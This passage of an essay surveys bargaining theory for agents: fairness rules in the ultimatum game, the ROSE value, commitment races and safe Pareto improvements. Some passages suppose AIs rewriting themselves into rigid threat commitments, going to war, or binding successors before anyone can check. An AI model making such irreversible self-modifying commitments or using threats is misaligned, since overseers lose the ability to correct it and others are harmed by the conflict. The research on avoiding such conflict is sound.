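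The players can reach average payoffs of $5 for the Proposer and $4 for the Responder within the ultimatum game. The Proposer offers $5 with probability 0.4 and $4 otherwise, and the Responder accepts $4 with probability 5/6. They then split the money 5:5 with probability 0.4, split it 6:4 with probability 0.5, and get nothing with probability 0.1. The Responder averages 67 cents more than if the Proposer always offered $4, and the Proposer averages $5 either way.

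That indifference is the scheme's weakness. A Proposer who announced that $1 was fair for the Responder would still get its $5. One commenter imagined "pirates", who maximise their own payoff first and, when two outcomes tie, choose the one that is worse for the other player. Armstrong's scheme gives pirates no reason to be fair, whereas even a tiny penalty under Yudkowsky's does. Someone else pointed out that a player could threaten to change its fair point without losing anything. The reply was that every system is open to this, even random dictator, where a player can always promise to be kinder if the other promises the same.

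Another commenter noticed that Armstrong's scheme is Yudkowsky's with the penalty set to zero. A larger penalty puts more pressure on others to adopt your idea of fairness, but it wastes more when they sincerely disagree. The commenter who invented the pirates accepted that agents who could read each other's code perfectly would shrink the penalty towards zero, and called punishment the "training wheels" of cooperation. For agents who can't be that sure of each other, a penalty of a cent or two seems worth keeping as insurance.

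### Fair sets

In *Cooperative Oracles*, Garrabrant (2017) introduced a series of posts, written with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon, that formalizes this kind of bargaining. In their version, an outcome *r* lists every player's strategy, meaning the probabilities it assigns to its actions. Each player *i* has a fair set F*ᵢ* of outcomes where it doesn't feel exploited.

Each player's fair set F*ᵢ* must come from a map *fᵢ* that takes each outcome *r* to a set of acceptable strategies for player *i*. F*ᵢ* contains exactly the outcomes where the player's own strategy belongs to *fᵢ*(*r*). The map must be a Kakutani map, meaning that there is always at least one acceptable strategy, any mixture of two acceptable strategies is acceptable, and the map has a closed graph, so acceptability carries over to limits. Each player therefore has some response that leaves it unexploited,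 whatever the others do.

These conditions guarantee an outcome acceptable to all the players. Combining the maps gives a Kakutani map on whole outcomes, which has a fixed point by Kakutani's theorem. Here, a fixed point is an outcome in which every player's strategy is acceptable to that player. The fixed points are exactly the outcomes that lie in all the fair sets, and they form a compact (closed and bounded) set F. Because a continuous utility function reaches a maximum on a compact set, we can select the outcomes in F that are best for player 1, then the best of those for player 2, and so on. The remaining outcomes are Pareto optimal within F, but may not be Pareto optimal in the whole game.

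Garrabrant's second example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the players cooperate with probabilities *p* and *q*. Their utilities are 2*q* − *p* and 2*p* − *q*, so full cooperation gives 1 each and full defection gives 0. Each player thinks it should cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always does, for 1.1 to itself and 0.8 to the other. It also imposes a penalty. For each unit by which it falls short of 1.1, the other must fall at least 0.1 short of 0.8. For the first player, this means

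0.8 − (2*p* − *q*) ≥ 0.1 × (1.1 − (2*q* − *p*))

which simplifies to *p* ≤ (40*q* + 23)/70. The second player's condition is the same with *p* and *q* swapped. The best outcome for both that satisfies the two conditions has *p* = *q*, so 70*p* = 40*p* + 23 and *p* = 23/30. Both cooperate about 77% of the time and get about 0.77 each. With no penalty, as in Armstrong's scheme, they would get 0.8 each, so most of the shortfall from 1 comes from their incompatible ideas of fairness and only a little from the penalty.

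The procedure doesn't always give a single answer. If the second player cooperates unconditionally and considers any outcome fair as long as it cooperates, the first can cooperate with any probability, and all the resulting outcomes are Pareto optimal. Adding a third party who can't act but wants the other two to do badly makes every outcome Pareto optimal, since any gain for them is a loss for the third party. A later part of *Cooperative Oracles* handles this by ignoring players on whom the others don't depend. But a commenter pointed out that this fix fails if the third party can give one of the others a ten-billionth of a unit of utility, and Garrabrant agreed that they hadn't solved this.

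The approach appeals to Garrabrant because it turns a group's problem into separate problems for its members. Each player specifies what it considers fair, and the procedure determines the rest. He wrote that the question of how a player should decide what is fair was "still wide open".

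## What counts as fair, and who commits first

Game theorists have several formulas for a fair division, and the best-known ones agree on how to split $10. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the players' gains over the disagreement point, which is what each gets if bargaining fails. Here each would get nothing, so if both players value every dollar equally, the product is *x*(10 − *x*), where *x* is one player's share, and it is largest when each gets $5. The Shapley value gives each player the average of what they add by joining the group, taken over every order in which the players could join. The first to join adds nothing and the second adds $10, so each player again gets $5.

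The CoCo (cooperative-competitive) value starts with an even split of the largest possible total. It then adjusts the split by half the value of a contest in which each player tries to maximise its own payoff minus the other's. The contest is a tie here, because the Responder can refuse any offer below $5 and the Proposer needn't offer more. The CoCo value is therefore also $5 each.

Small changes to the game can end this agreement. Suppose the players can divide the money however they like, except that the Responder can't take more than $6. The Nash solution is still $5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, another standard formula, makes the players' gains proportional to the most that each could get, which is $10 for the Proposer and $6 for the Responder, so the Proposer gets $6.25 and the Responder gets $3.75.

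A more serious problem with the CoCo value is that it rewards players for inventing ways to hurt each other, as Diffractor (2022) points out in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*. A player who can do $1,000 of harm to the other at no cost to itself can demand $500 for not doing it. If the Proposer had this power in the $10 game, the CoCo value would give it $505 and leave the Responder with a loss of $495.

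Diffractor blames the assumption that having more options never leaves a player worse off. In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver whose car never had a steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent swerves. If the car had a wheel, the opponent could demand that its driver swerve some of the time. Diffractor first suggested using an equilibrium as the disagreement point, so that each side's fallback is its best response to the other's rather than a threat meant only to frighten the other side. But games often have many equilibria. All nine splits of the $10 are equilibria, for example, so the players would have to bargain over which one to use as the fallback.

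### The ROSE value

Diffractor's next proposal, also from 2022, was the ROSE value, short for Random-Order Surplus Extraction. It applies most simply to two players who can pay each other. Player 1 gets

R₁ = ½ max(U₁ + U₂) + ½(E₁ − E₂)

and player 2 gets the rest of the largest possible total. U₁ and U₂ are the players' payoffs before any payments, and E₁ is the most that player 1 could extract by moving first:

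E₁ = max over *a*₁ of [max over *a*₂ of (U₁ + U₂) − max over *a*₂ of U₂]

Player 1 commits to an action *a*₁. Player 2 would then choose whatever was best for itself, but player 1 pays it just enough to choose what is best for the pair, and keeps the remainder. E₂ is the same with the players swapped. (Both players can also randomise, in which case the payoffs are averages.)

The formula averages player 1's payoff over who moves first. Player 1 gets E₁ if it moves first, and the pair's total minus E₂ if player 2 does. A power to do $1,000 of harm is now worthless, because using it lowers both the pair's total and the victim's best payoff by $1,000, and these reductions cancel out.

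Diffractor doesn't work out the value for the ultimatum game, but we can do so here. The Proposer's actions are the offers from $1 to $9, and the Responder's are its acceptance policies. A Proposer who moves first with an offer of *x* dollars can extract 10 − *x*, which is at most $9. A Responder who moves first by refusing everything below *k* dollars can extract *k*, which is also at most $9, and randomising doesn't help either of them.

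| Who moves first | Its commitment | Proposer gets | Responder gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Offer $1 | $9 | $1 |
| Responder | Refuse anything below $9 | $1 | $9 |
| Average | | $5 | $5 |

These are the two lopsided results that an LDT agent can get from a CDT agent, and the ROSE value averages them.

Diffractor also connects the value to Yudkowsky's acceptance rule. Suppose each player takes the most self-serving view of fairness, that it should get $9 and the other $1, and uses the rule to keep the other's average at or below $1. Each would end up with about $1. If they treat this outcome as the disagreement point and split the remaining $8 evenly, each gets $5.

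But the answer depends on how one describes the game. If the Responder can only accept every offer or refuse every offer, it can extract just $1 by moving first, and the formula gives the Proposer $9 and the Responder $1. A commenter on Diffractor's proposal gave the example of a baker who has already baked some bread and can either give it to a customer or bin it. By the ROSE value, the customer should pay him one cent, however much she wants the bread. If she moves first, she pays him just enough to make him prefer giving it to her, and if he moves first, he extracts nothing, because she has no action of her own for him to influence. But if he could name a price from $1 to $9 for bread worth $10 to her, and she could accept or refuse each price, they would be playing the ultimatum game and he would get $5. He can also do better by phoning her before he bakes, because she would then pay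 $1.01 if the ingredients cost $1.

The baker's cent is awkward because the argument for the ROSE value is most complete in games like his. Diffractor proves that when one player can act and the other can only pay, only the ROSE value satisfies a short list of axioms, including resistance to threats. Diffractor later found a similar proof for games where both can act, but wasn't entirely satisfied with the axioms it needed.

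Diffractor also admits that, although the value resists harm a player could do regardless of what the other does, a player can still profit from a conditional threat, which spoils the outcome of every response except those the threatener likes. The threatener's gain depends on what it stands to get and doesn't grow with the harm it could do. In the $10 game, the Responder's policy of refusing everything below $9 is a conditional threat, and it accounts for the difference between getting $1 and getting $5.

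Some games in which the players can't pay each other also have several ROSE solutions. All of them are at least as good for both players as tossing a coin to decide which player gets its favourite deal. Diffractor suggests that the players bargain again over which solution to choose, repeating this if necessary with less at stake each time, but hasn't proved that this works. Diffractor also has no argument that agents reasoning from simpler principles would arrive at the ROSE value.

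### Commitment races

A player with its own idea of a fair split may try to impose it by committing first. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo calls the resulting contest a commitment race. He has in mind agents that consider only the expected consequences of their actions, not how their options came about. Such an agent threatens others whenever it expects them to give in, and gives in to any threat it believes. In Chicken, the first driver to throw the steering wheel out of the window wins, and the $10 game rewards the first to commit in the same way.

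Whether an agent commits "first" depends mainly on what it knows when it commits, and little on the time. An agent that learns of a commitment before making its own will adapt to it, so each wants to commit before learning much about the other, and therefore before thinking for long. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, and the other any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet and go to war. In the game with the $6 cap, a Responder that insisted on $5 and a Proposer that wouldn't go above $3.75 would both get nothing.

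Someone suggested making commitments conditional, with exceptions for whatever the agent might discover later. Kokotajlo replied that the agent still has to decide which exceptions to make. While deciding, it may realise that some other agent will threaten it regardless, and give in by making an exception for that agent.

Yudkowsky thinks that only agents who act like idiots when faced with a commitment get into races to commit first. If a Responder demands $6 and threatens to refuse anything less, he would offer $6 with a probability just under 5/6, so that the Responder averages less than the $5 it could have asked for. Committing earlier doesn't help the Responder, because the calculation doesn't depend on when it committed. He expects the correct version of this reasoning to cover every such case.

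Kokotajlo agreed, but said that an agent who reasons like this isn't a consequentialist in his narrow sense, and he wasn't confident that the AI systems people build would reason this way. Wei Dai doubted that a good solution existed even in theory. He had been thinking about the problem on and off since 2009, and didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a decision theory, even informally. He thought it just as plausible that everyone would try to win the races as cleverly as they could, or would mix racing with cooperation. Yudkowsky accepted that there was a basic structural problem he couldn't resolve. He had been describing what a solution should look like, but couldn't derive one from first principles.

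One commenter explained why the rule might be hard to generalise. An agent that follows it ensures that the other agent's best response is to make a fair demand. But the other agent can do the same thing one level up, by punishing the first according to how far their ideas of fairness differ, so that the first agent's best response is to adopt the other's idea. Yudkowsky replied that sufficiently smart agents wouldn't reward each other for going up a level, and that he would refuse anything below $9 from an agent stupid enough to try. The commenter pointed out that refusing also loses the refuser money, and asked why most superintelligences should share Yudkowsky's intuition.

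I find no answer to that in the exchange beyond Yudkowsky's confidence in smart agents.

Deterrence also works only on agents that predict it and haven't committed yet. If the other agent has already bound itself to demand $9, a follower of the rule gets about 56 cents on average, instead of the $1 it would get by giving in.

In 2024, Mikhail Samin, another LessWrong writer, extended the rule to other games. In his version of Chicken, each driver loses 100 points in a crash. If only one driver swerves, that driver loses 1 point and the other gains 5, and if both swerve, both get 0. He treats 2 points each as fair, because the drivers can average that by tossing a coin to decide who swerves. If the other driver has committed to going straight and you swerve with probability *p*, the other driver averages 5*p* − 100(1 − *p*), which is less than 2 if *p* is below 102/105, or about 97.1%. If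 you swerve 97% of the time, the other driver averages 1.85 points and you lose about 4. You would lose only 1 point by always swerving, so the policy helps you only if it means you meet committed drivers much less often.

Samin would treat a stone with "Threat" written on it the same way, so that nobody gains by sending stones. A commenter objected that a driver should obviously swerve for a boulder rolling towards the car, so agents would have a reason to make themselves look like part of nature. Samin agreed about natural boulders. He would stand firm only against a boulder that somebody had created, or turned into, because they expected others to swerve. This policy requires the driver to know where the boulder came from.

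*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; ASI means artificial superintelligence) proposes that agents avoid learning about each other until they have committed to taking roughly half. If both claim 51% of a pie, they destroy a little of each other's share and end up with 47% each. The post's author later found a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception for anyone who became "a rock with an ultimatum" before learning of the exception. Giving in to these rocks seems harmless, because the exception can't have encouraged them, but then becoming a rock early may benefit an agent after all. A commenter had argued that refusing a rock punishes the earlier decision to become one. If most rocks turn out to be former bargainers in disguise, other agents will start to suspect and refuse all of them.

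### Making a clash less costly

Agents that can't agree on a fair split may still be able to agree on a less harmful way to settle the dispute. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change to how the parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, and sometimes leaves them better off, whatever their original strategies were. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022. For example, two parties about to fight over territory could instead hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting it as the war would have. They avoid the fighting without having to agree on who deserves the land.

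*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) constructs SPIs from programs that read each other's code. Each program has a default way of bargaining. If both programs can renegotiate, they first work out what their defaults would do against each other. If the result is wasteful and both propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise they keep to their defaults. In one example, two AI assistants must choose one of three meeting times. Each owner has a favourite time, worth 3 to that owner and 1 to the other, and the third time is worth 1 to both. If each assistant insists on its owner's favourite, there is no meeting and both owners get 0, but programs that renegotiate can fall back on the third time.

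The programs now have to agree on an improvement, which is another bargaining problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve it by letting each program name a set of improvements it would accept, depending on the other program's code. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome from the overlap that no other outcome there improves on for both players. A player's worst efficient payoff is the least it gets anywhere on the Pareto frontier. Under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, a player never expects to lose by including in its set a fallback that raises the other player only to that other player's worst efficient payoff. The other player could have got that much by giving in completely, so the fallback gives it little reason to hold out. If both players include such fallbacks, each is sure of at least its own worst efficient payoff.

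In the $10 game, this guaranteed minimum is $1 each. Suppose both programs demand $9. Without renegotiation they get nothing. With it they are sure of only $1 each, the average they would get by splitting the money evenly one time in five and getting nothing otherwise. The other $8 may still go to waste, and if the game allowed offers of $0 and $10, the guarantee would be worth nothing. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that players can fail to do better than this minimum even if they renegotiate repeatedly. The guarantee helps much more when a clash is far worse than giving in. In Samin's version of Chicken, a driver's worst efficient outcome is to swerve alone, so two drivers who would have crashed lose at most 1 point each instead of 100.

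Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) use a different method in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*. The players first play a "token game", in which their moves are only symbols. They commit beforehand to act in the real game according to the result. The token game has the same strategic structure as the original but better outcomes, so the players should play it as they would have played the original. Both can therefore accept it even if each expects to do better than the other.

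No such token game exists for the $10, even if the players can also commit to destroying money. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that this method fails in any two-player game that has more than one possible payoff on the Pareto frontier after clearly irrational actions are removed, and the ultimatum game has nine. Payments between the players don't help either, because the players already share the full $10 in each of those nine outcomes.

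Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that players can find an SPI in almost any game whose total payoff varies, by selling an outsider a bet on the token game's outcome. Suppose the outsider thinks the two players have a one in five chance of clashing over the $10. The players could commit to collecting the money even if they clash and giving it to the outsider, who would pay up to $2 in advance for this promise. If they split the $2 equally, each is a dollar better off whatever happens, and neither has a new reason to bargain harder.

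The Center on Long-Term Risk, where DiGiovanni and colleagues did their work, published a research agenda on SPIs in April 2026. In it, the Center warns that the ability to make binding commitments could worsen conflict between AIs. For example, two AIs might each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource before either can check what the other has done. Each could promise to back down if the demands were incompatible, but might fear that the other would exploit this promise by demanding more. An SPI could make such a clash less harmful without changing either demand. The Center expects advanced AIs to use SPIs by default, but worries that the AIs or their overseers will make hasty commitments that rule SPIs out.

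The agenda calls for more work on the 2024 result's assumptions that players commit independently of each other, can verify how the other's program would have responded to different programs, and don't expect others to bargain harder against programs that renegotiate. The agenda also identifies a flaw in the main algorithm, which offers its fallback unconditionally and so leaves a more aggressive opponent with little to lose. Making the offer conditional looks like a simple fix, but the Center had not yet confirmed that it works.

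Even with that fix, a player might demand more from the start because it expects an SPI to make any clash less harmful. For example, it might demand 60% whether or not its opponent takes part in the SPI, when it would have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that the opponent wouldn't. Researchers haven't settled whether the opponent should then refuse to take part. The Center also plans to test whether current AI models recommend commitments that would rule out SPIs, and has so far found the models mostly poor at reasoning about the subject.
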